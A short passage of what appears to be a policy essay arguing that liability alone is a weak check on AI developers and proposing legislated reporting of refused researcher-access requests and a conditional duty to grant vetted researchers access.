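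Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. A company worth $20 billion would lose the same amount in a $200 billion disaster as in a $20 billion one. Victims would also have to show that the model caused their injuries, which may be impossible without the kind of access that researchers want. And a developer might avoid outside research because a report of a flaw could become evidence that it knew about the danger. Liability would work better alongside a rule that developers cannot deny researchers access for fear of what they might find.

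None of these measures would help a researcher whose question the developer dislikes and no official or auditor wants to ask. How often that happens is unknown, because developers do not have to report their refusals. A legislature could require those reports immediately. It could also pass a duty to grant access that would take effect only if developers turned away more than, say, a quarter of vetted applicants in a year. The count of refusals would have to include applicants offered much less access than they needed, or developers could stay below the limit by giving everyone an ordinary account.
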